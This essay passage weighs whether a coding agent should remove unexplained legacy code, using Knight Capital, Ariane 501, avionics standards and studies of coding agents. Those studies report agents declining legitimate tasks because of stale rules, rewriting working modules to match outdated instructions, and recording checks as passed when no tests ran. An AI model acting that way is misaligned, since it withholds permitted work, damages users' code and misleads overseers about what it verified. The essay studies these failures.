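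The method makes assumptions that its inventors call unrealistic. The robot knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. Without that, it could not distinguish what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. Someone has also written the list of features by hand, so the robot already knows that broken vases are the kind of thing a person might mind. The worlds are small enough for the algorithm to go through every state.

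An agent that inherits a system has none of this. It may not know whether an unused function remains in the code by default or whether some automatic process would have deleted it. The important feature may also be missing from the agent's list, since nothing in the code would prompt it to consider something like the height of the clerk's shelves.

The algorithm's inventors suggest that a robot could learn the dynamics as it acts, but they expect this to be hard, since a single state contains no information about how the world changes. They also point out that people want some things that nobody arranged. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but humans didn't put it there, so the algorithm would never infer that we care. Similarly, the picking lists need the sequence in which `adjust_batch()` writes back orders, but that sequence came about by accident and nobody has ever had to protect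 it.

When the inferred reward conflicts with the specified one, Shah and colleagues add the two together, though they doubt that this is the best answer. The inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are, while a task usually requires changing something. They mention that the robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do. Asking seems clearly better for an agent under orders to cut costs than deciding for itself how much the company's unstated wishes should count.

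### Status quo bias

A sceptic could reply that this argument merely rationalises a reluctance to change things. People do have such a reluctance. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) review the evidence for status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their unreliable service and only 5.8% wanted the reliable kind. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

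Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they are claiming that its present value is better than any nearby value. Few values have that property, so they should explain why this one does. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect bias.

The agent can apply this test to its own caution by asking whether it would be bad to raise the limit in `adjust_batch()` from 500 units to 600, and whether it would be bad to lower it to 400. If it objects to both changes, it should be able to explain why 500 is better than either alternative.

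Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to meet the challenge, and three of them carry over to software. The first is to argue that some process has tuned the value. For example, evolution has probably kept the ratio of heart size to body size near its best by removing animals with worse ratios. They accept this argument only if the environment and the trade-offs have stayed the same, evolution had time to find the best value, and what it selected for is what we want. A maintainer should be equally strict about software. The limit of 500 is probably about right for those shelves if somebody adjusted it until the clerk stopped complaining that orders didn't fit, but probably not if a programmer chose it because it was a round number.

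Another answer is that switching takes money and work. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better, and the company might keep a poor limit because changing it would mean rebuilding the shelves.

The remaining reason to leave the function alone is risk. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty favours leaving things as they are only when the expected losses outweigh the expected gains, because surprises can also be good. They were writing about using genetic engineering to make people more intelligent, where they thought the unforeseen benefits could be enormous. Deleting a small dormant function is unlikely to bring a large unexpected benefit and could lose the company far more than it saves, so caution is still justified here.

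The test works best for a quantity that can go up or down, but a decision to keep or delete a function has no obvious opposite. A maintainer can ask instead whether the company would write the function today if it didn't exist. If it wouldn't, but the maintainer still wants to keep it, there should be some reason other than that it has always been there, such as a partner company that has come to depend on it.

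### Practices that outlive their reasons

A different objection is that a function can remain in place after it stops being useful, as happened at Levi's paint factory. Levi used an additive to treat the solidifying paint. The suppliers later corrected the faulty ingredient, so the additive was no longer needed, but the factory kept adding it. Albertus quotes Levi's comment that "life is full of customs whose roots can no longer be traced".

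A more famous example from the same chapter is an old varnish recipe that called for slices of onion in the boiling linseed oil, without explaining why. Before varnish makers had thermometers, they knew the oil was ready when a piece of onion began to fry in it. The onion stayed in the recipe after thermometers had made it pointless.

These stories show that a practice can start for an excellent reason and then continue for no reason. That weakens the inference from "somebody had a good reason" to "there is probably a good reason now". The stories are consistent with Chesterton's argument, since he explicitly allowed for purposes that a thing no longer serves. Once someone explained the onion, anyone could see that it was safe to leave out.

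They also suggest where that step is weakest. The onion and the additive were cheap and did no noticeable harm, so nobody had any motive to question them. Most unexplained code is like that. A small function that never fails and costs almost nothing can stay in a system for decades whether or not anybody needs it. (Whether such code is really harmless is another matter.)

### Code that machines wrote

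We have assumed so far that a human wrote the function. That assumption is safe enough for `adjust_batch()`, which nobody has changed in six years, but the agent will also find functions that a language model wrote last spring.

*Chesterton's Fence is no more*, a programmer's post from October 2025, describes a function wrapped around a request for a single value from a database. The function would try the request up to five times, doubling the wait after each failure. A language model had written the code and over-engineered it, and no outage had prompted the retries. In the past, someone reading the code would have assumed that a programmer had added them after an outage.

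The starting probability should be lower when a model wrote the function. Human programmers rarely write elaborate precautions without a reason, so such a precaution is decent evidence that something once went wrong. A model can easily produce the same precaution because its training data contains many like it. If the agent starts at 0.1 for a machine-written function instead of the 0.3 it would use for a human-written one, the function's survival of the same clean-up raises the probability to only 0.17.

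The post's remedy is to rely on tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. Under its rule, programmers should assume that any behaviour without a test is unnecessary and feel free to remove it. That could work well for a team that adopts the rule at the start, since everyone then knows to write a test for whatever they want to keep. Applying it afterwards to an inherited system would be dangerous, because whoever coded a legal cap in 2020 did not know that a missing test would later count as permission to delete it.

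Agents often seem to make the opposite mistake. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* (Perhaps worth considering) criticizes them for assuming that any code they find is there for a reason. For example, an agent will add a fallback to preserve a feature that the programmer wrote only yesterday and is now trying to replace. Because agents rarely remember why anything is there, each one preserves the restrictions it finds and adds a few more, until the code has to satisfy many requirements that never mattered. This is one programmer's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, a function that has survived fifty edits by agents has been through almost no selection, for the reason given in the last row of the clean-up table.

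*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that old code should be taken seriously even if a model wrote it, because people have since reviewed, corrected, tested and used it, and it has held up under real loads. A new replacement has been through none of that. The post also warns that letting an agent rewrite such code discards days of careful guidance from the person who supervised the first version.

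This is a good argument against rewriting code that works, but a weaker one against deleting code that may be useless. Months of real use tend to expose harmful code, because people complain and somebody fixes it, but code that does nothing useful, such as the needless retry function, could run for ten years without a complaint. So a long period in use should make the agent more confident that the function works, but only slightly more confident that anybody needs it.

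In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 real Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Every task began in a fresh session, so the agent didn't remember writing the code it found. Across five coding systems and two models, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, their success rate dropped from 33.6% to 19.6%.

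In one case, an agent treated the existence of code as a sign that the code was correct. Its first task was to make a program that reads lists of code changes accept them as plain text. The agent's code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed tests the agent could not see. In the next task, the agent had to add a similar ability elsewhere in the program, working in a new session. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it read the faulty line-splitting, copied it, and failed again.

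The averages suggest that the problem was earlier code that failed its tests, not machine authorship itself. In about two-thirds of the later tasks, the agent's own earlier code already failed some of the earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those tasks ended with everything passing. When that code passed the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code (57.0% against 54.3%, a difference that could be chance).

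Pan and colleagues' results bear on `adjust_batch()` only indirectly, because they did not ask whether anybody needed the code, and each system built only on its own earlier work. Some of the loss also came from unfinished work, since in 28% of the cases with inherited failures the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task. But the agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower when the inherited code ran normally but gave wrong answers. Such code looks finished, and an agent that assumes somebody had a reason for it is likely to build on it.

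An agent can at least avoid creating this difficulty for the next maintainer. If it adds five retries as a precaution, it can write a comment saying that no outage prompted them. The maintainer could then delete the retries without searching six years of records for an incident that never happened.

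## The cost of leaving unknown code in place

The 0.4% threshold for removing `adjust_batch()` is based on 200 dollars a year for its table as the only cost of keeping it. It leaves out the chance that a function nobody needs will one day run and do damage. This has happened on a large scale at least twice, at a stockbroker and on a rocket.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

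Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and split each into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter of the shares already traded to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, and the fault had no effect for seven years because nothing called the function.

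In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check the work. That server still had Power Peg, and the flag still switched it on.

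From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Then the eighth server received customer orders carrying the flag, and Power Peg began sending child orders without stopping.

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. The SEC (2013) announced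 that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The accident shows that a function can become dangerous without anybody editing it. Knight broke Power Peg by moving a counter and reactivated it by reusing a flag. The same could happen to `adjust_batch()`. Suppose a programmer finds the empty table of limits next spring, assumes nothing uses it, and fills it with the stock levels at which the warehouse should reorder. If a scheduler then runs `adjust_batch()` in December, the function will cut customers' orders down to those numbers.

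The case is weaker evidence for deleting code that nobody understands. Knight knew what Power Peg was and that it was out of use, so it could have deleted it in 2003 at little risk. The accident also happened while Knight was trying to remove it. If the new code had used its own flag, Power Peg would probably have stayed inactive. The SEC names several steps that could have prevented the losses, including a second check of the installation and a retest in 2005, neither of which involves deleting code. One accident also can't show how often old code causes trouble, because regulators don't issue enforcement orders about unused code that never runs.

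### Ariane 501, June 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, after an error in a function that had no use once the rocket lifted off.

The rocket tracked its movement with two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Before launch, an alignment function in each unit worked out which way the unit was facing. Its results had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had asked for this extra running time more than ten years earlier, for previous Ariane models. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, it let them restart without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, so they could still use a short launch window.

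Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 without proof that the change was necessary.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit format into which the alignment function was converting it. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later, because both were running the same software on the same flight. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated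 as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket veered, broke up and triggered its self-destruct system.

The alignment function's years of good service on Ariane 4 had shown only that it worked at Ariane 4's speeds, so leaving it unchanged in a new rocket was riskier than it looked. In its first recommendation, the board said to switch the function off immediately after lift-off and added that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed."

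Protecting the variable that failed would probably also have saved the flight, without removing the function. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. A ground test using Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The board also found no explanation in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, which made the mistake hard for outside reviewers to catch.

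The function's earlier history shows the risk of removing code hastily. Ariane 4 used the quick restart once, on a flight in 1989. An agent that saw a feature used once in all those launches might have called it dead code, but deleting it before 1989 could have made that mission miss its launch window. The value of having the alignment function in flight depended on the rocket.

### Dead code and deactivated code

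Engineers who write aircraft software handle unused code according to whether anybody meant it to be there. The avionics standard DO-178C inherited this distinction from DO-178B, and MathWorks' *Dead code coverage* quotes the DO-178B definitions. In these standards, dead code results from a design error, cannot run on the aircraft, and is not called for by any requirement. Deactivated code is there by design, and either should never run or runs only in certain configurations, such as when a technician has set a particular hardware pin. Developers must remove dead code, but they may keep deactivated code if they verify that nothing can switch it on by accident.

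DO-178C, published in 2011, added the term "extraneous code" for anything present because of an error, whether or not it can run. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that developers should also remove this code. They may leave it in the source only if they show that it is absent from the program installed in the aircraft and that procedures will keep it out of later releases.

Power Peg could still run, so it was closer to deactivated code that nobody had verified than to dead code in this narrow sense. The rule for deactivated code would have required Knight to show that no order could switch Power Peg on, and anyone checking that in July 2012 would have had to look at the flag.

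The distinction is harder to apply to `adjust_batch()` because the agent doesn't know what the author intended. A working paper from the standards group ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 lists legitimate reasons for keeping code that doesn't normally run. The code might handle a hardware failure or help with diagnosis, or it might have been switched off temporarily. Avionics developers can check whether a piece of code belongs to a requirement because they have to keep records linking the two, but the ordering system has no such records. Even specialists have trouble with the terms. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide from the US aviation regulator, the 2011 revision reworded the definition of deactivated code to correct "numerous misconceptions" about it.

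NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* describes a procedure that an agent could follow without knowing what the code's author intended. An engineer describes what the unused code does and compares the advantages and disadvantages of keeping and removing it. If the code stays, the engineer records the reason and explains why it poses no risk to the mission. NASA notes that a mission's tests usually cover only what that mission requires, so unneeded code tends to fly untested.

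### How large companies delete code

Some companies have so much code that they have automated the search for unused parts. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a tool called SCARF, and Norman (2023) describes Google's equivalent, Sensenmann. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes Uber's Piranha, a narrower tool that removes old feature flags and the code they no longer select. Feature flags are switches that let a company turn a feature on for some users and not others.

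| Tool | How it finds candidates | What happens before deletion | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARF (Meta) | Maps which code refers to which, adds records of actual use, and picks out whatever nothing live can reach | Searches for the name as plain text; engineers review the change, except in some languages where the tool merges it automatically | Over 100 million lines in more than 370,000 changes |
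| Sensenmann (Google) | Finds libraries that no program includes, and programs that nobody has run for a long time | Skips a list of exceptions; engineers review the change | Over 1,000 deletions a week, and nearly 5% of all Google's C++ code |
| Piranha (Uber) | Finds flags that are on or off for everybody and that nobody has altered for a set period, such as eight weeks | The flag's author accepts, edits or rejects the change | About 2,000 flags |

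Meta's figures for deleted code are large but hard to compare over time. The company's article gives the total five years after the project began, whereas the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reports 104 million lines "in the last year alone". Both can be true only if nearly all the deletions came in the final year. Norman reports an estimate that Google's tool has repaid its cost tens of times over in saved maintenance, because engineers no longer test or update programs that nobody runs.

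SCARF and Sensenmann combine a search of the code with records of what ran, because either alone can make unused code look used. A code search would count the code for a photo page as live if a list of web addresses still mentioned it, even if no visitor had opened the page in years. If an automatic test runs a library every night, the logs show activity even though no real program uses the library. Sensenmann therefore ignores test runs and treats each test as part of the library it checks, so that the two are kept or deleted together. Likewise, if the agent found nightly calls to `adjust_batch()`, it would need to know whether they came from a customer's order or a test.

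None of these tools determines why the code exists. They check for signs that something still uses it, then mostly leave the decision to a person. This seems reasonable where the logs are extensive and someone who knows the code can object. Uber, for example, keeps some fully switched-on flags as emergency switches for features that might crash the app. Piranha treats such a flag as stale, and the flag's author has to say that it isn't. Even at Uber, as Barik and colleagues note, the author may have changed teams or left.

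The agent has 90 days of logs and no known author, so it can use these companies' methods but has less reason to be confident in the results. The companies' published totals also don't show how often they were wrong. Meta says that incorrect deletions sometimes reach the live system, but not how many. It considers wrongly deleting code more serious than wrongly keeping it, so SCARF searches for names as plain text even after its map shows no connection.

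### Rules that outlive their reasons

Leftovers also build up in the instructions people write for agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied a personal collection of documents and scripts that three agent tools edited daily for six weeks. After any mistake that seemed likely to recur, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or an automatic check, but nothing removed the old ones. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. After being cut by hand to 11,877, they grew back to 15,122 by day 41.

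To see which fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures in isolated copies of the collection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times with the fix and three times without it. It declined one task in all six runs. In three of the other four, it avoided the original mistake with or without the fix. The remaining task was to add a new skill (a file of instructions for one kind of job) and update the number of skills wherever other documents mentioned it. Without the fix, which was an automatic check, it left some of these numbers out of date in all three runs. With the check, it got them right in both of the runs it completed.

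This is weak evidence that the other fixes are useless. One of them is a guard that blocks `git reset --hard`, a command that can delete uncommitted work. The agent never tried the command, so the replay did not test the guard. Even if a model made this mistake once in every hundred runs, three runs would still have a 97% chance of not showing it (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). The original failures also came from different models or tools, so the improvement may not be due to newer models.

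The study gives better evidence that old safeguards can cause problems. The guard blocked a harmless edit to a document because the text quoted a forbidden command. Another rule required agents to ask before doing inessential work close to a deadline. The copies contained a list of past deadlines, and the computer's clock made these look imminent, so agents declined the task in 16 runs across three models. The rule was unchanged but now applied in conditions its author hadn't planned for, much like the alignment function on Ariane 5.

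Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, it makes sense to retest a rule about punctuation after every model upgrade and drop it if nothing changes. Removing a guard against destroying work should require stronger evidence, because keeping it takes little effort and a rare failure could do serious damage. Most inherited code is harder to test than either, because the agent has no record of the situation that prompted it.

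### When leaving code alone becomes the riskier choice

The earlier calculation can include these risks. Suppose keeping `adjust_batch()` for a year costs 200 dollars and also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that it runs by mistake and causes a million dollars of damage. The expected cost is then 1,200 dollars. If wrongly removing it would still cost 50,000 dollars, the agent should remove it when the chance that somebody needs it is below 1,200 / 51,200, or about 2.3%.

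The cost of keeping the function grows every year, but a wrong removal does most of its damage once, because somebody complains and the company restores it. Keeping the function for ten years would cost 12,000 dollars, which would raise the threshold to 12,000 / 62,000, or about 19%. An agent that had searched thoroughly and put the chance that removal would be wrong at 8% should therefore keep the function for another year but not for ten.

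This can lead a cautious maintainer to keep postponing removal. If the agent compares costs over only the next twelve months, it will keep the function. If it learns nothing during that year, it will make the same decision again, and after ten years the company will have paid the larger sum. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent uses the time to learn something, for example by keeping logs long enough to include a December.

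The accident figures here are invented, and a maintainer will rarely have real ones. But judging by Knight and Ariane, the estimate should be higher if the function could do a lot of damage by running by mistake. Power Peg lost about 10 million dollars for every minute it ran, whereas `adjust_batch()` can only make orders smaller. The estimate should also be higher if anything can still call the function or if nobody has tested it recently.

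The most important sign is a planned change nearby. Both accidents happened when engineers put old code into new surroundings. An agent that is about to move the ordering system to another platform, or reuse a table or a flag, can no longer rely on the function's quiet record. It should settle what to do about the function first. If it decides on removal, it should finish that and check every server before giving the old name or flag a new meaning. (How to remove a function in stages is a matter for experiments on live systems.)

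### What a maintainer owes a function it keeps

If the agent keeps `adjust_batch()`, it should leave the next maintainer better informed than it was. A short comment above the function could do most of this:

> This function lowers order quantities to the limits in the database. Its purpose is unknown. It was not called from 1 September to 29 November. I searched the code, change history and support tickets for a reason and found none. I kept the function in case a yearly job needs it. The limits table should not be reused. The warehouse systems team owns the function, and its review is due on 15 January.

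An agent that keeps a function it doesn't understand should write a comment beside it stating what the agent does not know, so that nobody later takes the decision to keep the function as evidence that somebody understood it. The next maintainer may never find a separate report. The Ariane 5 inquiry board similarly recommended that engineers give the documents justifying their decisions the same attention as the code.

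The owner should be a team, since individuals leave, and the team has to agree to the job. Its main task is to answer questions and raise any objections when somebody plans to change the function or anything it relies on. The function also needs a test that runs after every such change. In 2005, such a test could have shown Knight that Power Peg no longer stopped when it should.

The review date should fall after the event that might reveal a need for the function, so the example uses January, after the December rush. If the new logs and the warehouse staff show that the original reason has gone and nobody has come to depend on the function since, the maintainer should delete it. In *Chesterton's true lesson*, Swizec argues that most engineers overlook this half of Chesterton's fence and keep improving code they could remove.

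A date in a comment is easy to miss. Uber built a bot to remind engineers about Piranha's unfinished deletions, although each one already had a named reviewer. An agent that starts every session without memory is even less likely to return to the function unprompted, so it should also schedule a new session for 15 January and include the note.

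## Investigating without changing anything

According to the comment above `adjust_batch()`, the agent looked for a reason for the function in the code, the change history and the support tickets, and found none. The significance of that result depends on what those sources could have contained. It makes sense to start with the sources that take the least effort to check, since an early answer can make the rest unnecessary. The table lists the main sources roughly in that order.

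| Source | Behaviour | Original purpose | Present role | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Nearly everything, except what depends on stored data | Hints in names and comments | Very little | Names may describe an older version |
| Change history | How the behaviour has changed | Sometimes a stated reason | Very little | A bulk copy can hide earlier history |
| Documents and tickets | What somebody expected | Often the best written source | Sometimes the names of users | They go out of date |
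| Callers and data flows | Where inputs come from and outputs go | A few hints | Which programs could depend on it | Searches miss indirect calls |
| Logs | What happened on real orders | Almost nothing | What used it in the period covered | Rare uses leave no trace |

### The code

The agent should read the table of limits along with the 40 lines of `adjust_batch()`. A table with one row for a discontinued chemical suggests a very different history from a table with 3,000 rows.

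Names and comments are the code's main clues to its purpose, and they can help a lot. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a program that the OpenAI model GPT-4o correctly identified as Minesweeper when it contained names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. But a name records what a programmer had in mind when they chose it, and the code may have changed since.

Language models also seem to trust names too much. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed functions and variables in working code without altering what it did. One version used placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another used names from an unrelated program. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative. With borrowed names, their answers often drifted towards what the unrelated program did. Neither different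 prompts nor further training removed the effect. The study tested old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so a current agent may do better.

The agent can check its description with little effort by pasting the 40 lines into a scratch file, replacing the names with placeholders, and having a fresh session describe the result. If the two descriptions differ, the agent's own was probably based partly on the names.

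### The change history

The change history records who changed which lines, when, and what else they changed at the same time. If the commit that added `adjust_batch()` also added a supplier's order form, the supplier is a good lead. The dates can be wrong, because when a team copies its code to a new system without the old history, every line appears to date from the day of the copy. A line marked as last changed six years ago may be older, and the date may only show when the company moved its code.

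Commit messages often omit what changed or why. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, read about 1,600 messages from five popular Java projects and found that around 44% lacked at least one of these. They counted a link to a bug report as a reason, but such a link doesn't help if the company has switched off its bug tracker.

Sun and colleagues drew their 63 commits from the same collection. Even after also searching bug reports, discussions and code comments, they found a stated goal for 61 commits, a stated need for only 34, and a mention of side effects for just two.

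These figures suggest a rough ceiling on *s*, the probability that a search would find the reason for a function that somebody needs. If the agent relies on written records alone and takes *s* to be 34/63, or about 0.54, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that somebody needs the function from the earlier 0.3 to only about 0.16. The drop should be even smaller for a private system with worse records. To lower the probability much further, the agent has to ask people.

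### Documents that contradict the code

A manual or support ticket may explain why a function exists. But the code may have changed since the document was written, so if the two disagree, the agent has to decide which to believe.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested this with instruction files, the project notes that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file that contradicted the code. For example, the file might specify Python's `print` command for progress messages when every existing module used a logging library. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. Xu and Wu set up each of the 16 kinds of conflict in both directions, so a model's general tendency to use one convention could not explain the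 results.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it. This made 320 runs in total. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

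| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that reported a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which the tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time but followed the file anyway. The Codex rewrites did the most damage. In those 20 runs, the agent changed working modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the runs.

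Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the two sources. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. On this view, the added sentence worked because it was also an instruction.

In all 40 projects the file was the outdated source, so following the code was always right, and the result doesn't show that the sentence made the agents better judges of evidence. In the earlier case of the legal cap and the emptied table, a compliance manual that still listed the cap would be right and the code would be wrong. The request to report every inconsistency is the safer half of the sentence to copy, because it helps no matter which source is wrong.

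A wrong document can be worse than none. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which the existing code followed the better of two practices. Agents chose that practice every time when a written standard matched the code, 33% of the time when they had only the code, and never when the standard required the worse practice.

Outdated documents can also make a failed check look like a success. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a project whose instruction file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. The command ran no tests. But the agents passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and that program finished normally, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of its 40 runs with the old command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that tested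 nothing. It still fixed the bug in all 40. Across the study's 732 runs, which also covered two other outdated instructions, no agent corrected an instruction file, so the next session would have had the same problem.

### Callers and data flows

The agent can find out which programs could use a function by building a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Most tools draw this map from the code without running it.

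Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, studied three tools that map the calls in Java programs without running them. They compared the maps with the calls made when the programs ran, and examined 1,459 calls that the maps had missed. In one simple case, a program stores a component's name in a variable and uses that variable to load the component. The tool OPAL can trace the call only if the name is written as fixed text in the loading instruction. Otherwise it omits the call without warning.

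The ordering system could hide a call in the same way. If a settings file contains the word `adjust` and the program adds `_batch` to it, neither a call graph nor a text search for `adjust_batch` will find the link. Rafieian and colleagues built a system that adds warnings to the tools at the points where their analysis fails. On programs not used to develop the warnings, these flagged between 74% and 92% of the gaps. "No callers found" is much better evidence when the agent also knows that the tool's analysis didn't fail anywhere.

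Having a caller doesn't prove that a function is in use, either. If two functions call each other and nothing else calls them, both will look active to a search that checks one function at a time. Meta changed SCARF to analyse the whole map of dependencies instead of checking items singly, which lets it detect such loops. With that change, it removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of Meta's largest codebases.

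Following the data can reveal dependants that never call the function. The picking-list program doesn't call `adjust_batch()`, but it reads the orders the function has written. The agent should also check what writes to the table of limits. If someone in the compliance department edited a limit in August, somebody cares about the function, even if the logs show little activity.

### Ninety days without a call

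Before interpreting an empty log, the agent has to establish that a call would have left an entry. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero harmful events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to logs. The function may run on a server whose logs nobody collects, and Norman notes that Google has programs that run only where it can't get any logs. To check, the agent can pick a function that certainly ran last week and see whether its calls appear.

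Suppose the logging works. If calls arrive independently at a constant average rate of *r* per day, the probability of seeing none in 90 days is

*P*(no calls) = e^(−90*r*).

If the function ran more than about once every 30 days on average, the chance of seeing no calls in 90 days would be less than 5%. Statisticians call that rate the 95% upper bound on *r*, and they approximate it with the "rule of three", which divides three by the length of the record (here, 3/90 calls per day). Lowering the bound to one call a year would take three years of empty logs.

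The calculation assumes a constant rate, but business software often runs jobs on a calendar schedule. The surviving logs cover 1 September to 29 November, so they would show no trace of a job that runs every 31 December. A few days of logs would be enough for the agent to detect such a job if they included that date.

The agent can combine these possibilities in one estimate. Suppose 80% of the functions somebody needs run at least weekly and would almost certainly show up in a 90-day window. The other 20% run once a year, on dates the agent doesn't know, so the window misses each of them about 75% of the time. The probability that a needed function shows no calls is then about 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. We may assume that a function nobody needs would show none.

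The starting probability of 0.3 in the earlier examples already took the quiet logs into account, and the agent must not count them twice. So suppose instead that the agent arrived at 0.45 before opening the logs. The silence changes this to

*P*(needed | no calls) = (0.45 × 0.15) / (0.45 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 1) ≈ 0.11.

That is a large drop for little work, but 0.11 is still far above the removal threshold of 0.004. To reach the threshold, the agent would need further evidence that is about 30 times more likely if nobody needs the function than if somebody does. The 0.11 is also slightly too low if yearly jobs tend to run at the end of December, because these logs would miss all of them. In that case, the 0.15 becomes 0.20 and the 0.11 rises to 0.14.

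If the logs stay empty until mid-January, they will have covered the most likely date for a yearly job. The remaining possibilities will mostly be jobs that run on other dates and functions that wait for something unusual, such as an emergency shutdown. The agent would learn little about an emergency function from more months of ordinary operation, so it would have to look for evidence of the emergency itself, in the design documents or from the people who would handle it.

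### What analysis and observation cannot settle

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete an order. If one could, we could give it a program that runs a calculation that touches no orders, then deletes an order. This program deletes an order exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every calculation.

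Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies classical results of this kind to a gatekeeper that approves programs under fixed rules. Every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a rule such as "never open the safe", watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no reliable rulebook can approve every program that obeys the rule.

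One can even construct a safe program that the rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one. The program searches forever, and the safe stays shut.

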